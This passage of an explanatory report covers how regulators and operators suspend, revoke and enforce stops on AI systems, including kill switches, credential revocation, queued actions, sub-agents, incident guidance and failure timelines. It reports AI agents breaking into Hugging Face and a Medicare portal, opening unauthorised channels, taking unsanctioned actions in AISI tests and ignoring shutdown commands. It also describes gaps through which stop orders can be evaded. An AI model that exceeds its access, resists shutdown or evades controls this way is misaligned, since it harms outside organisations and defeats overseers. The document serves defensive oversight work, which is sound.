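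California's revised rules fill a similar gap by letting the DMV limit the number of vehicles, where they drive or the conditions in which they operate, without suspending the whole permit. Previously, the DMV could only ask a company to accept such limits. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. A company that expected to win a dispute over full suspension might have refused.

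In the EU, by contrast, nobody needs a licence to release a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, so the Commission has no licence to revoke. Article 93 of the AI Act instead lets it require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. It can fine a provider that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties, so the Commission can't yet enforce those duties against every model.

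### Who should decide

The office that approved a system knows the evidence best and can act without first studying the file. But withdrawing its approval means admitting a problem with its earlier decision. Utah's office refused the medical board's request to suspend the prescription pilot that the office had arranged, though it had a reasonable argument for refusing. Approving offices don't always defend their earlier decisions. In the Makena case, the centre that had approved the drug also tried to remove it from the market.

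A separate safety body has less of a stake in the original approval. California comes close to this arrangement. Its DMV and Public Utilities Commission have overlapping authority over driverless cars, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). San Francisco had asked the commission to impose safety requirements before letting the services expand. The commission approved the expansion in August 2023, and the DMV suspended Cruise ten weeks later.

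How two bodies share the power to withdraw authority matters as much as their independence. Suppose each has a 70% chance of stopping a failing system and a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a good one, and that their mistakes are independent. If either body can act alone, they stop 91% of failing systems and about 10% of good ones. If both must agree, they stop only 49% of failing systems and 0.25% of good ones. Letting either body act alone suits temporary suspension, and requiring agreement may suit permanent revocation. In practice their mistakes will often coincide, because both bodies depend on the operator for information.

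Courts are more useful for reviewing a suspension than for ordering one, because a judge has no stake in the approval and is better placed to settle disputed facts, but is usually slow. California's DMV accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers about how far its cars could drive themselves. An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025, and in December the DMV adopted a decision that supported a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences. The DMV first gave Tesla time to correct its marketing, and in February 2026 it accepted the correction without suspending sales. The same department had stopped Cruise 11 days after the department received the full video.

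An automatic rule avoids delay and reluctance. A brief by the U.S. Department of Justice describes one in an earlier version of the law on nursing homes. An agency could respond to a home's failings with a lesser sanction, such as stopping public payments for new patients. If the home still failed to comply after eleven months, termination became mandatory, with a full hearing afterwards. If Makena's approval had ended automatically when the second trial failed, the drug would have left the market about four years earlier. But the same rule would also remove a useful drug after a badly designed trial, so it works best where the measurement is hard to dispute.

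These options can be combined. The insurer could let its risk officer suspend the claims system without asking anyone, while only the board could revoke its authority. A wrongful one-week suspension would cost £2,800 in staff time, which is tolerable for the sake of a quick decision. It is harder to decide what should happen if the board cannot agree. In that case, a suspension that lapses after a week would put a possibly faulty system back to work, while one that continues until the board decides would in effect revoke the authority without a stated reason. For payments to claimants, keeping the system suspended too long is easier to correct than restoring it too soon, provided that the claims department can demand a decision by a fixed date.

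## Making a revocation take effect everywhere

Suppose the insurer's board revokes the claims system's authority at 3 p.m. A minute later, the insurer's central record shows that the authority has ended, but updating the record doesn't stop payments. The bank still accepts the system's token, the program is halfway through a claim, approved payments are waiting for the evening run, and a garage is about to start a repair on the system's instructions. The exposure window stays open until the stop order has reached the bank, the program, the payment queue and the garage.

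| Where the order has to arrive | What can still act until then | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Central record | Services that stored an earlier approval | A check at every use, or approvals that expire quickly |
| Credentials | Any program that holds a working key | The issuer cancels the key |
| Running program | Code that the model has already written or started | Someone ends the process and blocks its restart |
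| Queue | Approved actions that have not yet happened | A new check at the moment of action |
| Sub-agents | Helpers with permissions of their own | Permissions that end with the one they came from |
| Other organisations | A garage or supplier that relies on the system's word | Notice |

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced a central stop mechanism for its research on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and can halt the model's output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

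1. A researcher's program registers a job with Control Room. It receives an identifier, which links the job to an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe enough to run.
2. The program attaches the identifier to each request for model output.
3. Before the inference engine, which runs the model, fulfils a request, it checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
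5. The program can keep sending requests, but the engine refuses them at the next check.

OpenAI's kill switch takes up to 35 seconds to stop a job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI as explaining that the system caches approvals to cope with the volume of requests. It stores a recent approval and reuses it for a short time, so a job can still look authorised just after someone has stopped it. If a job requests output ten times a second, one approval stored for 35 seconds replaces 350 checks. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero, which would require it to check every request afresh or cancel stored approvals as soon as a stop order arrives.

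According to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*, OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers' own programs vary widely and change often, while the engines have fewer and more uniform code paths. Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* reports that some models have acted against stop instructions in tests, so a stop mechanism should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

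The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that someone or something must first notice the problem and decide to intervene. OpenAI's target for issuing an alert is 30 minutes, about 50 times as long as the stop itself. A stop also does not undo what has already happened. The nine-second deletion at PocketOS would have finished before the stored approval ran out.

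The surrounding program also keeps running, so it could still finish running a script that the model wrote a minute before the stop. Control Room covers only research, and Raj reports that OpenAI has other systems for taking down the models it serves to customers. The 35 seconds is OpenAI's own figure, and the company hasn't published independent test results or said how often it has used Control Room.

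### Credentials and running programs

PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* explains that an AI agent in a company usually acts through a real employee's or system's login, so its activity looks to security software like an authorised user doing authorised work. To withdraw the agent's access, the company needs to know which logins the agent can use. Saul (2026), who manages a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, advises organisations to list these before anything goes wrong. The list should cover service accounts, API keys (passwords that one program presents to another), delegation tokens and any trust between services.

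An incomplete list leaves the agent with part of its power. Suppose the claims system has a token for the bank and an account in the claims database. If the insurer cancels only the token, the system can no longer pay anyone, but it can still mark claims as refused.

How quickly a cancellation takes effect depends on the service that receives the token. A service that looks up each token's status can refuse a cancelled one immediately. If a service checks only the signature and expiry date, a cancelled token works until it expires, which is one reason to keep tokens short-lived. Many systems also hold a longer-lived refresh token that obtains new short-lived ones. The insurer has to cancel that too, or the claims system can use it to get another token.

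Only the issuer can cancel a key, and the issuer may not know that it should. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* takes an example from an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys to outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had leaked. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Shutting down OpenCode's service would not have cancelled those keys, because each account holder had to cancel them through the provider.

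Ending the agent's program is a separate job. The security company CrowdStrike sells a tool for this, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. CrowdStrike says the tool stops the agent from executing, prevents it from relaunching on the same machines and blocks its access to the company network. Preventing a relaunch matters because many companies use software that automatically restarts any program that stops. An administrator still has to trigger the tool.

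Few organisations have automated even the decision to block an agent. In a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals, cited by PYMNTS, 11% said their organisation automatically blocks an agent that goes beyond its task. Another 38% require human approval first, and 24% only record what the agent did.

### Orders already in the queue

An action waiting in a queue can remain there after the authority for it has ended. Shajari deals with this by giving each state of an agent's authority a version number, which rises by one whenever the agent's effective authority changes. The amounts below are illustrative.

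1. A trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000. It requests one for $8,000, and the authorising service approves it under version 41.
2. The order joins a queue.
3. New evidence cuts the agent's limit to $1,000, and the version number rises to 42.
4. A worker, the program that carries out queued orders, picks up the $8,000 order.
5. An enforcement point compares the order's version, 41, with the current one, 42, and rejects the order.
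6. If the agent still wants to trade, it needs a complete new approval under version 42, which an $8,000 order would not get.

Without the comparison in step 5, the worker would have submitted the order, because somebody had validly approved it. A system that reacts only when someone edits a policy or cancels a credential would not have stopped it either, because nobody did so in this example.

The version number only counts changes to the agent's authority, so the enforcement point would also reject a $500 order from version 41, even though it fits the new limit. The order would need a second approval, but the enforcement point only has to compare two numbers. Shajari adds an optional second number for conditions that affect a single action. If a manager withdraws consent to one trade, that number changes while the agent's general authority stays the same.

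The check has to happen at the last step before the effect, because authority can change at any point until then. A check when an order enters the queue shows only that the agent had authority at that moment, and it misses any order that reaches the broker by another route. Shajari allows the check to sit in several places, including a tool gateway, the worker or the system that the agent acts on, as long as it guards that last step.

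Even then a small gap remains, because the worker could read version 42 and submit an order just as the version rises to 43. A database can close this gap by checking the version and making the change in a single transaction. An outside broker usually offers nothing similar. Shajari tested the rejection only at a local gateway in front of a simulated broker.

Control Room checks authority where a model produces output, which is the right place to prevent further output but not to stop a payment the model has already ordered. In the claims system, that payment would have to be stopped at the bank, where the last step takes place.

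Pausing a system but leaving its queue intact can make matters worse. OpenAI describes a fault in the automated systems that assign computing capacity to its models. A circuit breaker had paused some scheduling operations, but other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and temporarily took several inference engines out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. No AI agent was involved, but an operator that suspends an agent should also clear or recheck the agent's queue before lifting the suspension.

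Whether to cancel queued actions depends on why the authority ended. Suppose the insurer sends its payments and refusals once a day at 6 p.m. If the board revokes the system's authority at 3 p.m., 21 hours of decisions, about 875, are waiting. At a 3% error rate, about 26 of them are wrong and would cause £525 of harm if sent, but holding the batch would delay correct answers to the other 849 claimants. The board should hold and recheck the batch if it acted because of the errors, but can send it if it only wanted to change supplier.

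### Sub-agents

Stopping one agent does not automatically stop the agents it has started. Suppose the claims system's permission lasts ten minutes, and the system can give its invoice reader a new ten-minute permission at any time during that period. The insurer renews the system's permission one last time. If the system starts an invoice reader in the last second of its ten minutes, the reader has permission until minute 20. If the reader can start a helper in the same way, the helper has permission until minute 30.

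If permissions last *L* minutes and there are *n* levels of agents, an agent at the last level can act for up to *nL* minutes after a revocation. If no permission may outlast the one it came from, the limit is *L* minutes, however many levels there are. This rule hardly restricts agents, because an agent with a one-minute task rarely needs more time than its parent has left.

A faster method is to check the whole chain of delegations before each action, so that one cancelled link stops every agent below it. But every action then depends on several lookups, any of which can fail. Control Room instead uses a shared job identifier, and CIOL reports that a stop applies to all the models and engines working under it. This covers sub-agents only if they inherit the identifier, so a sub-agent that registered its own job would escape the stop.

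These methods also assume that the grantor knows which agents are working together. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents set up unauthorised communication channels, and a list of approved delegations would not have included them. And if a helper works for another company, the insurer can cancel the permissions it issued but cannot retrieve a claim file the helper has already copied.

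### Apparent authority

American agency law has long dealt with outsiders who do not know that an agent's authority has ended. Under section 3.11 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which rests on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did. Apparent authority lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority, and the principal usually ends it by giving notice.

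Suppose a human claims handler has approved repairs at the same garage for five years. The insurer dismisses him on Tuesday without telling the garage, and on Wednesday he approves a £400 repair. Under this rule, the insurer would probably have to pay, even though the handler no longer had authority to approve it. The insurer would probably owe nothing if it had told the garage on Tuesday.

The rule applies less clearly to software. If DeMott is right that an AI system is a tool and not an agent, section 3.11 does not cover it directly. But a garage has at least as much reason to rely on an approval from the insurer's own system as on a phone call, and a court might treat the approval as the insurer's own statement. The insurer should therefore assume the system's approvals will bind it until its business partners know the system's authority has ended.

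It can prepare by keeping a list of everyone the system deals with. It can also agree with garages in advance that an approval counts only if they confirm it on a status page. A garage that skipped the check would then have a harder time arguing that it reasonably relied on the approval. Checking the page can also stop a repair before it begins, whereas a notice after the work has started only affects who pays.

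### The American guide to agent incidents

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies published advice on agents that exceed their instructions: NIST, which develops technical standards; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which works on protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks. Their guide, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it may also help those that deploy them. The guide calls these systems "super intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

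The guide defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An unauthorised payment can qualify even if the agent does not attack any computer. A near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

The ten voluntary practices fall into five stages. The examples for the last four come from The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

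| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; make staff ready | Build ways to block, contain or end an agent's activity quickly |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors | Plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds |
| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence; shut down undesired activity | Have a shutdown policy for monitor outages as well as for misbehaviour |
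| Recover | Verify containment before restarting agents | Check that the shutdown mechanism works |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; inform the public | Share near misses with NIST and the NSA |

The preparation stage most affects whether a stop order works. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access their task needs and using single-use infrastructure where possible, which leaves fewer places for an agent to persist. They also recommend a written policy that sets the response to each defined scenario, with software to enforce it automatically. They single out unmonitored use of a model and copies of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A copy running on someone else's computers would never contact a service like Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*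 reports that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system.

The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and to test their controls before relying on them. The guide also recommends drills. A useful drill for the insurer would be to revoke the claims system's authority on a quiet morning and then try a small payment with each credential on its list.

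The definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker induced, for example by planting instructions in a document the agent reads. The BeyondTrust article objects that this distinction is hard to apply during an incident, when investigators have the agent's identity, permissions and log but don't yet know why it acted. The objection is sound for stop orders, because a payment to a fraudster costs the insurer the same whether an attacker or the system's own error caused it. The insurer should therefore stop the system first and classify the incident later.

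Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's guide does too little to protect organisations that an agent harms. The guide isn't written for them, and its monitoring advice omits the identities, OAuth grants and API tokens through which an agent may reach them. Parnes works for a security vendor and so has a commercial interest in pointing out this gap. The guide does ask operators to set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders, but an outsider whose key has been compromised also needs to know how to cancel it.

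### When the authorising service fails

Control Room fails closed. If a fault or an attack takes the service down, the engines reject every request until it returns. The Insider reports that at launch this applied to research on frontier models, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to its other research within days.

A drawback of a central authorising service is that one fault can stop everything. In December 2024, a new monitoring service overwhelmed the software that manages OpenAI's large computing clusters. ChatGPT and other services were degraded or unavailable from 3:16 p.m. to 7:38 p.m., according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*. The software that failed did not authorise jobs, but a central authorising service could fail in the same way.

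An accidental outage is a weak reason for the claims system to fail closed. Stopping for four hours costs £33 if the error rate is 1%, while running for four more hours costs £100 if the error rate is 5%. As with suspension before a hearing, the threshold is 25%: stopping is cheaper on average only if the chance that a stop order is in force when the outage begins is higher than that. Revocations are rare, so the chance is far lower in a random outage.

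But outages may not be random. If a system keeps running whenever it cannot reach the authorising service, a fraudster could defeat a stop order by blocking the connection. So could an agent that has learned to exploit the infrastructure around it. Outages would then be most likely when a stop order was in force. For the insurer, £33 is a small price for preventing this. For an AI developer whose agents can break into other companies, the harm from continuing could be far larger, which makes failing closed (stopping when the service is unreachable) the better choice even if the developer loses a considerable amount of research.

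Broad stops can be very disruptive. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. The company says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. When the problem lies in a single job, job identifiers reduce the disruption by letting the operator stop only that job.

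A grace period can reduce the number of needless stops. The claims system's ten-minute payment permission already provides one, since its last approval can let it keep working through a shorter outage. The right length depends on how much damage a system can do during it. Ten minutes is tolerable for the claims system, but a coding agent could delete several databases in that time.

Some services cannot stop safely, but Bucci and colleagues' exception for emergency systems need not cover everything those systems do. A hospital system that loses contact with its authorising service could keep showing doctors their patients' allergies, since withholding them is dangerous, but block deletions of records, which can wait until the connection returns.

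## How long withdrawal takes in practice

OpenAI's Control Room can take 35 seconds to stop a job, but that is only the last part of the exposure window. The whole window has three parts:

exposure window = detection time + decision time + execution time

Detection runs from the start of the failure until a trigger fires or a person responsible for the system learns of the problem. Decision time is how long people then take to order a stop, and execution lasts until the order has taken effect everywhere. The extra harm is:

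extra harm = decisions per day × extra error rate × window in days × harm per error

Suppose the claims system's error rate rises from 1% to 3%. The insurer checks every decision and notices the rise after 0.3 days, or about seven hours. The board takes two days to decide, and stopping the system takes 35 seconds. In those 2.3 days the system makes 2,300 decisions, about 46 more of them wrong than at the old error rate.

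| Part of the window | Time | Extra wrong decisions | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.3 days | 6 | £120 |
| Decision | 2 days | 40 | £800 |
| Execution | 35 seconds | 0.008 | 16p |

Most of the harm happens while the board is deciding, and an instant kill switch would save 16p. But when most of the harm happens depends on how closely the insurer watches. If one clerk rechecks 20 decisions a day, detection takes about 15 days, and 300 of the roughly 340 extra errors happen before anyone notices. An insurer should therefore find out which stage of withdrawal takes longest before paying to shorten any of them.

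If the system became 100 times faster, it would make 100,000 decisions a day. If each part of the window took as long as before, there would be 4,600 extra wrong decisions and £92,000 of extra harm. But detection could be faster, because the cumulative-sum test needs about 300 checked decisions, which the system would now make in about four minutes. An insurer that could still check every decision immediately would again notice after about six extra wrong decisions. The board's two days would then add 4,000 more, and the 35 seconds nearly one. To keep the total at 46, the board would have to decide in about 28 minutes.

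Checking everything would take 100 times as many staff. If the insurer kept its one clerk, detection would still take 15 days, and the system would make 30,000 extra errors in that time, costing £600,000.

### Five timelines

The table divides five real failures in the same way. Two involved ordinary software: a trading program at the American broker Knight Capital, and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded money back from people who had received welfare. The other three involved AI agents that developers or evaluators ran internally in 2026.

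| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Soon after the market opened | Most of 45 minutes | No separate figure |
| Robodebt, July 2015 to November 2019 | Some officials had doubts before it began | Up to 52 months | No separate figure |
| Hugging Face, from 8 July 2026 | 11½ days | Up to 5½ hours | First stops on 19 July, last on 29 July |
| Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 | Up to 54 days | 29 days to tell Australia | 5 days for the agency to read and confirm |
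| UK AI Security Institute, 25 to 28 July 2026 | About 3 days | Under an hour, including execution | Included in the hour |

Delay counts here as detection time when nobody reads a warning, and as decision time when somebody reads it and decides against stopping. Better alerts can shorten only detection time.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes a faulty software update at the company. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock market. At 8:01 a.m., an internal system began emailing staff about an error this had caused. It sent 97 messages before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review such messages.

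When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously, and senior staff saw large positions build up in one account. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then the system had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

During those 45 minutes, the technology team searched for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which spread the fault to those servers. Staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from, so part of the delay was still detection. But Knight could have disconnected the system without knowing the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

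Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, and at the average rate they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its other trading strategies. In a system this fast, the time it takes to carry out a shutdown also matters. At Knight's average rate of loss, 35 seconds would have cost it about $6 million.

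Robodebt lasted far longer, from July 2015 to November 2019, according to *Part A* from Australia's public service commission (APSC). The scheme relied on income averaging, which spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year. Welfare payments depend on income in each fortnight, so averaging gave wrong results for people with irregular work. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights without work.

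The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, examines how officials set aside concerns about the scheme's legality while designing it. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. On that basis, all 52 months count as decision time. The commission also concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. Counting from then is more generous to the government but still gives almost three years of decision time.

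The last eight months of robodebt are the hardest to attribute to slow detection. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that a government solicitor advised in March 2019 that Madeleine Masterton had a "very good" chance of winning her court challenge to a A$40,000 debt. The government did not wind the scheme back until November.

OpenAI had an early opportunity to stop the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June 2026 about activity inside its research network. Staff on call linked the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an internal software service failed, investigators found that agents had compromised it. OpenAI took the service offline that day, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

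The events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion began the next day, and agents compromised parts of the company's live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the tests. Most of the delay between 8 July and the first stop was therefore due to slow detection. Completing the withdrawal took another ten days, because OpenAI found one more version of the model family and shut it down only on 29 July.

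Staff saw the 27 June alert and decided not to stop the test. OpenAI began to shut the tests down 22 days later. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. However, a short pause might not have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI interrupted its cyber tests in early July and then resumed them.

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. It did so two days after detecting the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. One victim can therefore end its own exposure while the agents still have access elsewhere.

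In the Medicare case, OpenAI was slow to notice what its agent had done and then slow to tell Australia. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

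- **19 June:** The agent gains access early in the morning, Australian time. Some reports give the date as 18 June.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the access, after a review of past training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
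- **15 September:** The agency confirms the vulnerability.

The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. These dates don't show how long the agent remained active, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had set up ongoing access or seen patient records. But during those months Services Australia didn't know about the weakness and so couldn't fix it, and someone else might have found it.

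OpenAI took 29 days to report the access after documenting it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Australian government systems had missed the access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

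The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, acted much faster once it knew of a problem. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Starting on 25 July, agents in ten of these runs took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. A security alert on the morning of 28 July prompted the test team to review the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

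Nearly all of AISI's window passed before it detected the behaviour. Its general security monitoring raised the alert, and AISI acknowledges that a monitor built to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but AISI adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

### How far the timelines can be generalised

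The five cases were included because something went wrong, so they cannot show how long withdrawal usually takes. Organisations rarely publish details of quick withdrawals. Suppose 100 companies each have to stop a faulty system, and 95 do it within an hour while five take a month. If only those five become news, outsiders will think withdrawal takes a month.

Undetected failures are missing too, which makes detection look faster than it is. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may not have noticed. Any case it finds will have taken months or years to detect, compared with three days in July.

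Detection took longer than the decision in the Medicare and AISI cases, and in the Hugging Face case if measured from 8 July, so the cases do not show that the decision is usually the longest part of withdrawal. None of these three involved a deployed service that paying customers relied on, so they provide little evidence of how quickly a company would withdraw a profitable one. Their dates come largely from OpenAI and AISI themselves, whereas outside investigators examined Knight and Robodebt.

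### Why people hesitate when they have evidence

AISI could easily stop its tests, since no customers relied on them and it could run them again. Stopping is harder when a system brings in money. AAP's *Grossly disappointing* reports that Robodebt recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019. The Cabinet had adopted the scheme as a Budget measure, so ending it would have left a gap in the government's planned savings.

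The claims department would have the same incentive to delay, on a smaller scale. At a 3% error rate, the system saves £400 a day in staff time and does £600 of harm, so the insurer and its claimants together lose £200 each day it runs. But if the claimants bear all the harm, the department still gains £400 a day by delaying withdrawal, much as Covis earned money from Makena while its hearing was pending.

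Money already spent is a worse reason to wait. If the insurer spent £50,000 on connecting the system, it cannot recover that sum by letting the system make more mistakes. People may still keep using it because stopping would make the expense look like a waste. Possible refunds, by contrast, are a future cost that can grow with every delay. If averaging was unlawful in 2019, it had been unlawful from the start, so ending Robodebt invited claims for money the government had been collecting for years. An official who put off the decision in 2017 would have risked even larger refunds by 2018.

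Checking disputed data is sensible, but a temporary stop need not wait for the check, any more than it need wait for a hearing. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk ran slowly when trading was heavy and produced inaccurate reports, so staff had some reason to doubt what they saw. Services Australia likewise had to check that OpenAI's email described a real vulnerability. The claims system gains £200 a day at a 1% error rate and loses £200 a day at 3%, so the insurer should suspend it if 3% is the more likely rate, and doesn't need proof until the board considers revocation.

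The people who have the evidence may also lack the authority to order a stop. One of OpenAI's internal teams observed unexpected agent behaviour in May, but in early July its significance was still not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate and who may pause or end the affected activity.

AAP reported that a former minister in the Robodebt case said he had followed departmental advice in good faith and that the advice was wrong. If that is true, the department failed to pass on what its own lawyers knew. But his account shifts blame to the department, so it is weak evidence of what ministers could have found out by asking.

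Even people who agree can be slow if they act one after another. If the claims department, the lawyers and the board each take 16 hours to approve a stop, the decision takes two days. If they all consider it at once, it takes 16 hours and prevents about 27 errors that would have happened during the longer wait.

Fear of admitting error is harder to prove because officials seldom write it down, but the Masterton case comes close to proving it. After receiving the solicitor's advice, the department dropped Masterton's debt, which avoided a Federal Court hearing on whether income averaging was legal and left the scheme in place for everyone else. The commission also found that in early 2017 the government had used the media to attack people who complained, instead of abandoning or drastically revising the scheme.

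Public attitudes probably made the scheme harder to withdraw. In the commission's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner argued that politicians largely set attitudes to welfare and should abandon the "narrative of taxpayer versus welfare recipient". A government that had presented the scheme as protecting taxpayers could not easily announce that many of the debts were wrong.

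An insurer could make the same mistake by quietly settling each complaint while the system keeps deciding other claims. To prevent this, it should count every confirmed error towards the trigger's running total, including those it has already corrected or compensated. Someone outside the claims department should keep the count.

The grant can also settle much of the decision before anything goes wrong. If it lets the risk officer suspend the system as soon as the total reaches the threshold, and the officer acts within an hour, the number of extra errors falls from 46 to about seven. The board can still take two days to decide whether to revoke the authority, but the system makes no decisions in the meantime.

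## What takes over, and how authority is restored

An operator can withdraw an AI system's authority in practice only if a simpler program, a safe stop or trained people can take over. When the risk officer suspends the claims system, 1,000 claims still arrive the next day. If an ordinary claim takes a handler two minutes, four handlers could decide them all, but an insurer that has kept only one would have 750 left over on the first day. If each day of waiting costs a claimant £1, that backlog does £750 of harm a day, and it keeps growing. The faulty system, with a 3% error rate, did £600 of harm a day. The board would therefore have a good reason to switch it back on, and could not keep its authority revoked for long.

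### A simpler controller

Engineers often cannot prove that their best control software is safe, but they can prove it for a much simpler program. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which builds on this. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, verified one stands by. A decision module watches the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state it cannot recover from. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws developed for the older 747.

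The module has to know when to switch. Engineers therefore calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. For many machines it has the form:

{ *x* : *x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1 }

Here *x* lists how far quantities such as position and speed are from their targets, and *P* is a matrix of weights derived from the simple controller's design. Under the simple controller, *x*ᵀ*Px* never rises, so a machine that starts inside the region stays there.

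A car travelling at 20 metres a second, with a simple controller that can do nothing but brake, at 5 metres per second squared, needs 40 metres to stop (20² ÷ (2 × 5)). If the module checks the car every half second, the car can travel another 10 metres between checks. The module must therefore order braking when an obstacle is still 50 metres away, or a little further if the complex controller might accelerate in the meantime. The car will sometimes stop when the complex controller would have steered around the obstacle.

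The insurer's version could be a rule that pays claims below £100 from people who have been customers for more than a year and refers the rest to handlers. The insurer can test every branch of such a rule. If the rule settles half of the claims, two handlers can decide the other half.

A simple controller fails if it takes over too late, or if the engineers' model of the machine is wrong, as it might be after a wing is damaged. It also fails if both controllers rely on the same faulty input. For example, if a fraudster has corrupted the policy database, the insurer's rule will pay the fraudster just as the model did. For many tasks given to AI agents, there is no simple controller that could take over. Nobody can write a short, verified program that repairs arbitrary software, so a coding agent's fallback is usually to stop.

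### A safe stop

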